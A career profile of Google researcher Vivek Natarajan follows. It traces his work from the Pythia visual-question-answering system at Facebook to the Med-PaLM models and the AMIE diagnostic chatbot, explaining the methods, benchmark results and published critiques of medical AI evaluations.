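# Vivek Natarajan: career from vision-language research to medical AI at Google

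## Education, Facebook and the first years at Google, to 2021

Vivek Natarajan is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, who works on AI for medicine and science. His Google Research biography names him as the lead researcher behind Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, the first AI systems to reach passing and expert-level scores, respectively, on questions from the US medical licensing examination. He also co-leads AMIE, a system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, and co-led the AI co-scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses. Over the decade his career covers, medical AI went from classifying single images to holding conversations with patients.

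A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, and training adjusts those numbers using examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and hold conversations. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems.

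### Education and first jobs

Natarajan grew up in several parts of India. He told Analytics India Magazine (2023) that it had always bothered him how much people in small towns and villages had to go through to get basic medical care. He earned a bachelor's degree in electronics engineering at the National Institute of Technology in Tiruchirappalli (NIT Trichy). As an undergraduate, he and a few friends mocked up an app called "Ask the Doctor, Anytime Anywhere", according to Business Insider's *After seeing Parkinson's take his father, this Googler found a new mission* (2026). Analytics India Magazine dates the app to 2013.

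The app combined hand-written rules with the machine learning of the time. In this kind of program, known as an expert system, people write down a specialist's knowledge in the form "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". Natarajan said the app "clearly did not work well", and the team dropped it. He attributed this only to the age of the techniques. The usual problem with such programs is that someone has to write every rule, so a phrase like "my neck won't bend" matches none of them unless someone anticipated it.

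He worked as an engineering intern at the chip maker Qualcomm and finished a master's degree in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin in 2015. He then took his first job, at Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021, and called Meta in later profiles even for the years before that). There he worked on speech recognition, conversational systems and multimodal systems, which handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images. Some of this work went into the News Feed and Messenger. *Vivek Natarajan*, his biography at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he teaches part-time, credits him with several patents and with putting AI models into products that had hundreds of millions of users. By 2017 he was at the company's research laboratory, Facebook AI Research, where he did the work that first made his name.

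### Pythia and the 2018 VQA Challenge

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a written question about it, such as "What is the man holding?", and has to reply with a word or a short phrase. Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, who helped release the first large dataset for the task in 2015, later became Natarajan's co-authors at Facebook.

Scoring is less simple than it looks, because people describe the same thing in different words. The makers of the benchmark therefore collected ten human answers to each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, and a third of a mark for each person if fewer did:

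accuracy = min(number of people who gave the answer ÷ 3, 1)

If six people answered "racket", two "tennis racket" and two "bat", a system scores 1 for "racket", two thirds for "tennis racket" and 0 for "paddle". The official scoring program leaves out each person in turn and averages the ten results, which lowers the two thirds to 0.6. Papers report the mean score over all questions as a percentage. People don't reach 100% either, since they disagree with one another.

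With the first VQA dataset, systems could often guess the answer from the wording of the question and hardly needed the picture. The second version, VQA v2.0, addressed this by pairing each question with two similar photographs that have different right answers. The 2018 VQA Challenge, an annual contest, used this version, and Natarajan's team won it with a system named Pythia, after the oracle at Delphi.

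*Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018) started from the "up-down" model, the basis of the previous year's winner. An object detector, a network that has learned to find and outline things in pictures, marks out regions of the image and describes each one as a list of 2,048 numbers. Another network turns the question into numbers. The model then weights each region by its relevance to the question, so that for "What is the man holding?" his hands count for a lot and the sky for very little, and takes the weighted average. It multiplies this summary of the image by the summary of the question, number by number, and a classifier scores every answer on a fixed list. The regions are called "bottom-up" because the detector proposes them whatever the question is, and the weights are called "top-down" because they come from the question.

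The team kept this design and improved nearly every part of it a little.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on VQA v2.0, test-dev (%) |
|---|---|
| Up-down model | 65.32 |
| + changes to the architecture | 66.91 |
| + new learning-rate schedule | 68.05 |
| + newer object detector, fine-tuned | 68.49 |
| + more training data | 69.24 |
| + features from the whole image | 69.81 |
| + 100 regions for every image | 70.01 |
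| 30 copies of one model, averaged | 70.96 |
| 30 different models, averaged | 72.18 |

The changes to the architecture were mostly simplifications that made training faster. The team also gained more than a percentage point by adjusting the learning rate, which sets how much a model's parameters change after each batch of examples. This required no new idea about vision or language. They had seen signs that a higher rate would help, but training broke down when they simply raised it. So they started at the old rate of 0.002, raised it in steps to 0.01 over the first 1,000 batches, and later cut it tenfold at intervals until training stopped at 12,000 batches.

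They took more training data from two other collections, one of which contained dialogues about images, and split the dialogues into separate questions. They also mirrored the photographs, swapping "left" and "right" in the questions and answers. They made the last two changes to the single model after the contest deadline. One added features from a regular grid laid over the whole picture, because they suspected that a set of outlined objects misses the layout of a scene.

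On test-std, the benchmark's usual test set for published results, the single model went from 65.67% to 70.24%. This nearly matched the previous year's winner, which had scored 70.34% with an ensemble that averaged the predictions of 30 models. Pythia's own ensemble reached 72.27% (the contest entry had scored 72.25%). The team built it from 30 models with different detectors and different training data, which did clearly better than 30 copies of one model that differed only in their random starting numbers. Those copies tended to make the same mistakes, and adding more stopped helping at 70.96%. On the same test set, the advantage of the varied ensemble was 1.22 points. The paper's summary gives 1.31 because it subtracts a score on one test set from a score on another.

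Air Street Press wrote in a speaker profile (2026) that Natarajan led the winning entry. The paper is a better guide to his role, and it lists Yu Jiang, Natarajan and Xinlei Chen as first authors who contributed equally.

Pythia's software stayed in use after the contest it was entered in. The team published its code and trained models, and built the system from interchangeable modules so that other researchers could replace one part, such as the object detector, without changing the rest. Facebook then turned it into a general toolkit for research on vision and language. The release note, *Releasing Pythia to simplify building vision and language multimodal AI models*, lists support for training one model on several tasks at once and for spreading the training over many machines, along with working versions of earlier leading models for comparison. Facebook later renamed the toolkit MMF,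 short for "multimodal framework", and Natarajan is one of its authors.

### A model that can read

Pythia, the winning system, could not read text in images. If the answer to a question was printed on a sign in the photograph, Pythia could give it only if the same words were on its fixed list of answers, and even then its answer was mostly a guess. Every other leading entry in the contests of 2016 to 2018 also did poorly on such questions.

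*Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) addressed questions about text in images because blind and visually impaired people often ask them. An earlier project, VizWiz, had collected questions from these users about photographs of their surroundings. Up to 21% involved text, such as what temperature the oven was set to or which banknote they were holding. The standard datasets contained few such questions because sighted people had written them without this need in mind. VizWiz was small, and 58% of its questions could not be answered from the photograph.

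The team built TextVQA, a dataset of 45,336 questions on 28,408 images. They ran text-recognition software on samples from each category of a large public image collection, then drew more heavily on the categories with the most text, such as billboards and whiteboards. Annotators discarded pictures without text, wrote one or two questions for each of the rest, and supplied ten answers per question. Although the needs of blind users motivated TextVQA, its annotators were sighted, and it has tidier photographs and fewer unanswerable questions than blind users would produce. A good score on it would therefore not have shown that a system was ready for them.

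The answers in TextVQA were so varied that a fixed list couldn't cover them well. On VQA v2.0, a system that always chose correctly from the 3,129 most common answers would score 88.9%. On TextVQA, even a list of 8,000 answers would cap the score at about 48%, because names, times and licence numbers don't repeat often enough.

The team's model, LoRRA (for "Look, Read, Reason & Answer"), gets around the cap by copying words from the image. One part of it is an updated Pythia, which handles the image and the question as before. The other part runs a text-recognition system called Rosetta over the image, turns each word it finds into a list of numbers, and weights the words by their relevance to the question, just as Pythia weights regions. An ordinary VQA model assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list. LoRRA combines its two parts to assign probabilities to the words found in the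 image as well, then gives the most probable answer, whether it comes from the list or the image.

One example pairs a picture of crayons with the question "which brand are the crayons?" Rosetta finds the word "crayola" on the box and the word gets one of the M slots, so LoRRA can answer with it even if it never appeared in training. The fixed list is still needed because some questions depend on text in the image without asking for any of it. To say which team is winning, for example, a model must compare two numbers on a scoreboard and answer with something other than either number. LoRRA could copy only one word, and 8.9% of the questions needed several.

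On the validation set used during development, Pythia scored 13.04% without reading any text. Adding the recognised words as input raised that to 18.35%. A version that could only copy those words scored 20.06%, which suggests that many of the questions could be answered by copying. The full model scored 26.56%, and 27.63% on the final test set, where people scored 86.79%.

Most of that gap came from choosing the wrong answer when the right one was available, rather than from bad text recognition. The team calculated that a model would score 68.24% if it picked the right answer whenever that answer was either on the 8,000-item list or among the words that Rosetta had found. That would close roughly 41 of the 59 points between LoRRA and people.

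These scores are now only of historical interest, because the general-purpose multimodal models of 2026 routinely read labels, screens and street signs in photographs. Singh and colleagues had expected progress to come another way. They called it "hopelessly implausible" that a single undivided network would pick up all the necessary skills from VQA training alone, and concluded that researchers should build specialised parts, such as a text reader, into their models. Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted them, because today's models learn from vastly more than VQA answers. But the general models prevailed, and Natarajan's later work in medicine relied on them.

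### The move to Google and medical images

In 2019 Natarajan left Facebook for Google. He has said that he returned to the problem of access to healthcare because of his father's Parkinson's disease. He had also been following research on detecting disease in retinal photographs and breast cancer in mammograms at Google and at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory under the same parent company. Greg Corrado, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, was assembling a medical AI team and offered him a place. Natarajan objected that he knew nothing about medicine. He told Business Insider that Corrado replied, "just come over, and we'll teach you."

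Medical AI at the time consisted largely of classifiers, which take an image, such as a photograph of a rash, and return a probability for each condition on a list. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Natarajan's research in these years contributed to two such Google products: Mammo Reader, which looks for breast cancer in mammograms, and DermAssist, which classifies skin conditions. He was frustrated that Google could publish such work in the best journals while very few of the systems reached doctors or patients.

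Training data was part of the difficulty. A classifier normally learns from images that experts have labelled one by one, and in medicine the experts are doctors, whose time is expensive. A network trained on only a few thousand labelled images from one clinic may also do badly at another, where the cameras and patients are different. Researchers call the ability to handle such changes generalisation.

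In *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classification* (2021), Azizi and colleagues, including Natarajan, tried to make better use of unlabelled images. They used self-supervised learning, in which a network receives two altered copies of the same picture, perhaps cropped differently or with the colours shifted. The network is trained to represent the two copies with similar numbers and other pictures with different ones, so no doctor has to label the pictures. The team trained the network this way on everyday photographs and then on unlabelled medical images, before fine-tuning it on labelled cases. Because a patient's file often holds several photographs of the same skin condition, they also used two of those as the matching pair, which taught the network to disregard angle and lighting in favour of the condition.

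The new model named the right skin condition as its first choice 6.7 percentage points more often than a strong conventional model, which had learned from labelled everyday photographs before its medical training. On chest X-rays the gain was only 1.1 points on a measure of how reliably a model ranks diseased images above healthy ones. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), a follow-up with Natarajan as a senior author, examined how well models prepared in this way adapt to a new clinic. They needed between 1% and 33% of the usual retraining data to match conventional models in a new setting. This is a useful reduction, but both studies used stored images and could not show that patients would be better off.

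In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Google's Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM2 with Vivek Natarajan*, Natarajan looked back on four years in medicine and said that larger models and more diverse data had made systems more reliable and better calibrated, citing imaging as one example. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives each of a hundred moles an 80% probability of melanoma, about eighty of them should be melanomas.

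A doctor needs more than a well-calibrated probability. Suppose a classifier shows 80% for a patient's mole. That figure was right on average for the patients in the test data, but her patient may have darker skin than most of them, or a rare condition the classifier doesn't cover, in which case it will still divide its probabilities among the conditions it does. She can't tell which features of the photograph produced the number. The classifier also can't ask how long the mole has been there or whether it has changed, which are the first things she would ask. The patient also wants to talk to someone about it.

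Better image models could help with the first of these problems but would do little for the rest. According to the Business Insider profile, the questions that occupied Natarajan once he had settled in at Google included reliability, uncertainty, generalisation and interactivity. A classifier cannot address interactivity at all. By then Corrado had introduced Natarajan to Alan Karthikesalingam, a physician and scientist who had worked at DeepMind. In 2021 Natarajan and Karthikesalingam saw an early version of a Google language model that could pick up a new task from a handful of examples.

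## Med-PaLM and the test of medical knowledge, 2021 to 2023

The model was PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model, which Google announced in April 2022. Its largest version has 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Google trained it on web pages, books, computer code and social media conversations. Google had not built it for medicine, but a researcher could put a few worked examples before a new question, a technique called few-shot prompting, and PaLM would continue the pattern without further training. This was attractive in medicine, where a doctor has to spend time labelling each example.

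### A proposal over dinner

Karthikesalingam trained as a surgeon before moving into research, and he wanted an AI model that could complement his clinical work. He and Natarajan admired AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Natarajan remembers texting him to ask why the two of them weren't having the same impact. They had the decisive conversation in February 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Google's AI for Medicine Shows Clinical Answers More Than 90% Accurate* (2023). It lasted hours and continued over dosas at a restaurant near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, and by the end of the evening Natarajan had a first draft of a document on language models in healthcare.

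The draft became a proposal to Google Brain's Moonshots programme, which backed risky long-term ideas from researchers rather than managers. Natarajan told The Cognitive Revolution that the project's tagline was "sending foundation models to medical school". Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people adapt to particular uses, and he thought of one as a bright student who has read a great deal but never trained as a doctor. More than 50 researchers from Google Brain, Google Research and DeepMind eventually joined, according to *After seeing Parkinson's take his father, this Googler found a new mission*.

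One of them was Karan Singhal, an engineer who led two teams at Google Research. His old Google Research staff profile, *Karan Singhal*, credits him with "co-proposing and leading" the same Moonshot, while Natarajan's Google Research profile names Natarajan as the lead researcher. The credits on the two Med-PaLM papers are more specific. The first lists Singhal, Shekoofeh Azizi and Tao Tu as equal contributors, and Karthikesalingam and Natarajan as equal leaders. The second lists Azizi, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan as equal leaders.

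Singhal has since left for OpenAI. The Org's *Karan Singhal*, an online staff directory entry, dates the move to April 2024. He leads OpenAI's Health AI and AGI Benefits teams, according to his profile, Foresight Institute's *Karan Singhal*. Karthikesalingam is still at Google, where he leads AMIE with Natarajan.

### What PaLM already knew

The team wrote the first paper, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022), in five weeks over Thanksgiving and Christmas 2022, sometimes working 15-hour days. It appeared as a preprint that December, and *Nature* published a revised version under the same title the following July (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023).

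The team tested PaLM's medical knowledge with MultiMedQA, a benchmark it built from six existing question sets and a new one, HealthSearchQA.

| Question set | Source of the questions | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Style of the US medical licensing examination | Multiple choice |
| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance examinations | Multiple choice |
| PubMedQA | Abstracts of research papers | Yes, no or maybe |
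| MMLU clinical topics | Exams in subjects such as anatomy and genetics | Multiple choice |
| LiveQA | The public's questions to the US National Library of Medicine | Free text |
| MedicationQA | Consumers' questions about medicines | Free text |
| HealthSearchQA | 3,173 common health searches | Free text |

MedQA received most of the attention. In one of its questions, an antiviral drug relieves the symptoms of a 65-year-old man with stiff limbs, a tremor at rest and a shuffling gait, and the candidate has to identify the drug. This requires recognising Parkinson's disease and knowing that amantadine is an antiviral but levodopa, the obvious treatment, is not. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions, chose amantadine and gave the same reasoning.

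PaLM's score on MedQA questions with four options, where guessing earns 25%, rose sharply with model size, from 25.7% at 8 billion parameters to 58.9% at 540 billion. Flan-PaLM at full size reached 60.3%, about the pass mark of the real examination. The team then used self-consistency, in which the model works through each question 11 times with some randomness and the most common answer is taken. This raised the score to 67.6%, against 50.3% for the best earlier system. On PubMedQA, however, self-consistency lowered the score from 79.0% to 75.2%.

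Agreement among the repeated attempts also gave a rough measure of confidence. When the team sampled 41 attempts per question and withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, Flan-PaLM got 82.5% of the rest right. This relates to Natarajan's earlier interest in calibration, since a medical system should be able to refer doubtful cases to someone else.

The 67.6% is Flan-PaLM's score. The 67.2% that the team later quoted for Med-PaLM comes from a preliminary experiment in the preprint's appendix, in which tuning Flan-PaLM on exam questions made little difference to its score. The team built Med-PaLM itself for another purpose, tuning it separately on consumers' questions, and had not yet thoroughly analysed how this affected exam scores. Flan-PaLM did well on multiple-choice questions, but clinicians found that only 61.9% of its free-form answers to the public's questions agreed with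 the scientific consensus.

### Tuning a prompt instead of a model

Natarajan worked on the assumption that PaLM already had the necessary knowledge and had to learn how to use it. He compared the model to a huge library where someone needed to shine a light on the medical shelves. It also had to learn how doctors talk, for instance by saying "you may have this, but you need a test" when it was too early for a definite diagnosis.

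Ordinary fine-tuning would have meant adjusting 540 billion parameters, at great expense, with very little data. The team used a cheaper method that they named instruction prompt tuning:

1. Five clinicians wrote model answers to a sample of consumer questions and threw out the questions for which they couldn't give an ideal answer. The *Nature* paper counts 65 remaining examples, and the preprint counts 40.
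2. The team froze Flan-PaLM, so that none of its parameters could change.
3. In front of every input they placed a "soft prompt" of 100 artificial words. A language model turns each real word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers before processing it. The artificial words are lists of the same length, 18,432 numbers each, that start out random and correspond to no word in any language.
4. After the soft prompt came a normal written prompt, with instructions and sometimes examples, and then the question.
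5. Training adjusted only the soft prompt, to make the clinicians' answers more probable.

For each example, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log P(next word of the clinician's answer | soft prompt, written prompt, question, answer so far)

The loss is summed over the words of the clinician's answer, and it is small when the model assigns each word a high probability given the text before it. The soft prompt contains 100 × 18,432 numbers, or about 1.84 million, roughly one for every 300,000 parameters in the frozen model. Training took a few hours. A clinician then compared answers from several training runs and picked the version to use, because the team doubted that an automatic score would match a doctor's judgement.

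The soft prompt works as a general instruction on how to answer medical questions, and the written prompt adds what a particular kind of question needs. Natarajan said the team had debated whether the result should count as a new model. They decided that a million extra parameters justified a name.

### Doctors grade the answers

The team drew 140 questions from the three free-text sets and collected answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine other clinicians in the US, Britain and India graded the answers without knowing their source. They answered 12 questions about each one, including questions about its reasoning, its omissions and what might happen if someone acted on it. Five people in India with no medical background judged whether the answers were helpful.

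| Share of answers (%) | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with scientific consensus | 61.9 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Leave out important information | 47.6 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| Contain inappropriate or incorrect material | 16.1 | 18.7 | 1.4 |
| Contain material that is wrong for some group of patients | 7.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6 | 80.3 | 91.1 |

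A few dozen examples had brought the model's answers level with doctors' answers on agreement with scientific consensus and on possible harm. Singhal told Bloomberg that Karthikesalingam could easily pick out the model's answers at the start of the project but not by the end.

However, Med-PaLM's answers contained something inappropriate or wrong more than 13 times as often as the clinicians' did, and slightly more often than the model's answers had before the tuning. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the clinicians' examples taught the model to write longer answers, which omit less but have more room for mistakes. According to the appendix of the preprint, 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers contained an error of great clinical significance, and none of the clinicians' did.

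Clinicians found clinically important errors in 10.7% of the answers but potential harm in only 5.9%, which is hard to reconcile. The ratings are probably imprecise, because only one clinician graded each answer and the harm scale was designed for hospital incidents, where the circumstances are known. The preprint's introduction gives harm figures of 5.8% for Med-PaLM and 6.5% for clinicians, and Bloomberg reported that the model had done better. In the *Nature* version, the clinicians have the slightly lower figure, but with 140 questions the gap amounts to less than one answer. The low figure for bias is also weak evidence, because most of the questions did not mention what kind of patient was asking.

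The paper's own verdict was that Med-PaLM "remains inferior to clinicians".

### Med-PaLM 2

Google announced a successor in March 2023, three months after the preprint. It started from PaLM 2, a stronger general model that was also cheaper to train, so the team could drop the soft prompt and fine-tune all of the parameters (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*).

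The training data included about 193,000 exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, but only 64 examples from the free-text sets. The team repeated those 64 examples until they made up a quarter of the training mixture, because they would otherwise have had little effect on the model.

For multiple-choice questions they replaced the simple vote with a method called ensemble refinement. The model first writes 11 explanations, each with an answer. Given the question and all 11 explanations, it then writes an improved explanation and answer. It does this second step 33 times, and the most common final answer is used. Suppose seven of the first 11 attempts overlook the word "antiviral" in the question about the man with Parkinson's disease, and the other four don't. A simple vote would select levodopa, but a model given all the explanations can choose the answer from the four because their argument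 is better.

A later version of the paper, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, added chain of retrieval for free-text answers. The model drafts an answer, searches for sources relevant to its claims, and writes a final answer based on what it finds. This addresses a weakness of the first Med-PaLM, which could use only what it had learned in training.

Med-PaLM 2 scored up to 86.5% on MedQA. The top score came from a variant that the team trained only on multiple-choice questions, which did better on them than the unified model that wrote the free-text answers. The team checked whether the test questions had appeared in PaLM 2's training data by searching for each question's full text or any matching stretch of 512 characters. Natarajan said that for most of the test sets the overlap was below 10% and made no significant difference to the scores.

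In a larger comparison, physicians judged pairs of answers to 1,066 consumer questions, one from Med-PaLM 2 and one from another physician, on nine axes. They preferred the model's answers on eight, including agreement with medical consensus, where they chose the model 72.9% of the time. The exception was inaccurate or irrelevant information, which had also been a weakness of the first Med-PaLM. Google acknowledged that Med-PaLM 2 had not significantly improved on its predecessor on this axis.

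The team also wrote 240 adversarial questions to draw out harmful or biased answers on subjects such as suicide, vaccine misinformation and unequal access to care. Raters judged 90.6% of Med-PaLM 2's answers to carry a low risk of harm, compared with 79.4% for Med-PaLM.

Natarajan himself saw a problem with the comparison. The physicians had unlimited time and could look things up, but doctors tend to be brief, and graders may have preferred fuller answers. He wanted a new study in which physicians knew how people would use their answers and could be "the best possible version" of themselves. The *Nature Medicine* version added a somewhat harder test, a pilot study on real medical questions. Specialists preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of general physicians 65% of the time, but they still preferred other specialists' answers overall. This result is probably the fairest summary of how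 well the model answered questions in writing.

### Images and access

Med-PaLM M, the multimodal version, followed in July 2023. It handled text, medical images and genomic data across 14 tasks with a single set of parameters, whereas Natarajan's earlier imaging work had needed a separate classifier for each task. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023) reports that it matched or beat the best existing systems on every task in the team's new benchmark. Clinicians compared its reports on 246 old chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and preferred those of the best version in 40.5% of cases, which was short of a majority but striking for a proof of concept.

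Very few people outside Google could try the Med-PaLM models. Google released only the HealthSearchQA questions, not Med-PaLM itself, although Analytics India Magazine described the model as open-sourced. *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* did not test Med-PaLM because Google had not released it. From the spring of 2023, selected healthcare organisations, including the Mayo Clinic, had access to Med-PaLM 2 for trials. Google said the model was far from ready for patient care.

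### How expert was "expert-level"?

Natarajan called 86.5% expert-level, meaning the level of expert test-takers, who score about 85%. He added that the models had answered questions in the style of the licensing exam but had never been given the actual exam. He also conceded that the result was "good from a PR perspective" but a poor guide to usefulness.

Exam questions leave out much of what makes medicine difficult. Someone has already interviewed and examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, and the question has an agreed answer. Singhal and colleagues point out that getting information from patients is a large part of the work in a clinic. There, the man with Parkinson's disease might say that he has been getting slow, and the doctor would have to decide what to ask next without a paragraph about his gait or a list of five possible drugs.

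The exam scores were also weak evidence for the "medical school" idea. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 86.1% on MedQA, less than half a point below Med-PaLM 2. Natarajan replied that specialised training helped with free-text answers, where he reported an almost ninefold improvement on medical reasoning over Google's own untuned model. That benefit is plausible, given how much a few dozen examples had improved Flan-PaLM, but the comparison does not show whether Med-PaLM 2 wrote better answers than GPT-4.

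Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, told Bloomberg that a journal article was not a sufficient standard for using a system on patients. She wanted evaluations at each hospital, and said that without mandatory independent testing the public had to rely on the company's word. Her point was strong while outside researchers had no access to the model. Azizi, one of the model's leads, told the same reporters that Med-PaLM sometimes cited nonexistent studies in tests.

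Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google manager, objected to where such models would be used as well as to their errors. She feared that health systems with an incentive to cut spending would use them to provide less care. Natarajan said that for billions of people the present standard of care is "nothing", and that even an imperfect source of advice could be a large improvement. Where there were enough doctors, he expected the model to draft text for them to check and correct. Both could be right, since the same model might help a village without a doctor while a hospital used it as an excuse to employ fewer doctors. Tests of written answers can't show which effect would be larger.

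GPT-4 later scored above 90% on MedQA, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and the benchmark is now of little use for comparing the much stronger models of 2026. Google has moved its medical research from PaLM to its successor, Gemini, and in 2025 it released MedGemma, a family of smaller medical models that anyone can download.

Natarajan concluded that passing a medical exam does not make an AI system a doctor. Med-PaLM could answer questions but had not learned to take a patient's history. He and Karthikesalingam built their next system, AMIE, to do that.

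## AMIE: from simulated consultations to a clinic, 2024 to 2026

AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a language model that interviews a patient by text chat and then gives a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Natarajan and Karthikesalingam announced it in *AMIE* (2024), a post on Google's research blog.

Unlike a written exam, a patient interview requires the model to decide what to ask. If a patient has chest pain, a good doctor asks whether it gets worse on the stairs, which points towards the heart, or when breathing in, which points towards the lungs. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that doctors in some settings may reach 60% to 80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone.

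Tao Tu, who had also worked on Med-PaLM, is the first author of that paper, and Natarajan is the last author, the usual place for a project's leader. Tu's affiliation in a later AMIE paper, from August 2026, was Google DeepMind.

### Learning from simulated patients

The team first licensed transcripts of 98,919 visits to American clinicians and trained AMIE on about 89,000 of them, along with exam questions and summaries of medical notes. But transcripts cover only some diseases, and the speakers interrupt each other, joke and refer to things that the transcript doesn't explain. The team therefore had AMIE produce more conversations by self-play, in which copies of a system interact and learn from feedback on the result.

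1. AMIE receives the name of a disease, along with web passages about its symptoms, its treatment and the people who get it. It writes a fictional patient who has the disease.
2. One copy of AMIE plays this patient and another plays the doctor, while a third acts as moderator.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, comments on the doctor's performance. It might point out that the doctor never asked about medicines, or sounded brusque. The doctor then tries again with these comments in its prompt.
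4. The software discards conversations in which the doctor missed the diagnosis. It can check this automatically because it chose the disease in the first place.
5. The team fine-tunes AMIE on the remaining conversations, and the new version begins again at step 1.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. Self-play is best known from games such as Go, where the rules determine the winner, but in these conversations only the diagnosis had a definite right answer. The critic relied on written instructions to judge empathy and professionalism, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the training was limited by how well the team could describe a good conversation.

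Natarajan explained the idea in a 2026 talk, reported in Air Street Press' *Accelerating science and medicine with collaborative agents* (2026). Karthikesalingam had once advised him to choose the doctor with "more gray hair", and the team set out to give AMIE that experience through simulation. Natarajan said a doctor might see 10,000 to 50,000 patients in a career, whereas AMIE had held hundreds of millions of simulated conversations. That figure is far above the number per round in the published work, so it presumably includes later versions. Simulated conversations also differ from clinical experience because AMIE's patients can have only the symptoms that AMIE or its web sources supplied, while a real patient can surprise a doctor with something no textbook mentions.

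### The main trial

The team borrowed its test from medical schools, where students see a series of actors trained to play patients from a script. The trial used 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. In each one, an actor chatted by text with AMIE and with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Afterwards AMIE and the physician each submitted a differential diagnosis and a plan. Three specialists then rated each case.

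The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 axes, and the patient-actors did so on 25 of 26. The other three axes were ties. They covered whether the advice to seek urgent or further care was appropriate, whether the answers were free of made-up information, and whether mistakes were acknowledged. The last of these applied to only 46 cases.

AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors'. It had higher top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k on the list, for every k from 1 to 10. The doctors listed only about five conditions on average, which put them at a disadvantage for large k but can't explain why AMIE's first choice was also right more often.

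The team also gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' conversations and asked it for diagnoses. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses from its own interviews, and more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE was therefore roughly equal to the doctors at taking a history, the skill that Med-PaLM lacked, and its advantage came from interpreting the answers.

The ratings for empathy are harder to trust, because text chat put the doctors at a disadvantage. Doctors are used to talking with patients in person, by phone or by video, where they can hear hesitation or see pain. Those in the study had two practice sessions with the chat tool, while AMIE was trained entirely in written dialogue. AMIE also wrote longer and better organised replies, which raters may have taken as a sign of care. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan said the study probably underestimated the value of human conversations.

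The mix of patients was also unrealistic. Only ten scenarios were designed around someone with no worrying new diagnosis, whereas much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. In a separate simulation, AMIE's accuracy fell with patients who had low English literacy, which is a serious weakness for a project meant to widen access to medicine.

### Harder cases and specialist care

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested an earlier version of AMIE as an aid to doctors. Natarajan was again the last author. The study used 302 difficult published case reports. Twenty clinicians first wrote a differential diagnosis unaided, then revised it with either search engines and standard medical references or those plus AMIE.

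| Source of the list | Right diagnosis among the first ten (%) |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, unaided | 33.6 |
| Clinicians with search | 44.4 |
| Clinicians with search and AMIE | 51.7 |
| AMIE alone | 59.1 |

Natarajan has cited this study as evidence that doctors do better with AI as a thinking partner. The doctors did do better with AMIE's help, but AMIE alone was more accurate, so they probably left out some of its correct suggestions. The cases were unusual, however, and someone had already gathered and written up the facts.

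*Exploring large language models for specialist-level oncology care* (2025), which Google Research lists among Natarajan's publications, tested AMIE on 60 invented breast cancer cases. The team gave AMIE web search and a procedure for criticising its own drafts, but no special training in oncology. Its treatment plans were better than those of internal medicine trainees and oncology fellows, who are still in specialist training, but worse than those of fully trained attending oncologists. Only a few physicians took part in the comparison.

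Cardiology provides the best evidence so far for doctors and AMIE working together. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess the records of patients with suspected inherited disease of the heart muscle, with AMIE's help assigned at random. Three subspecialists, who did not know which assessments were assisted, preferred the assisted ones 46.7% of the time and the unassisted ones 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties. Clinically significant errors appeared in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Because the cardiologists worked from old records, the trial could not show whether AMIE's help would have improved patients' health.

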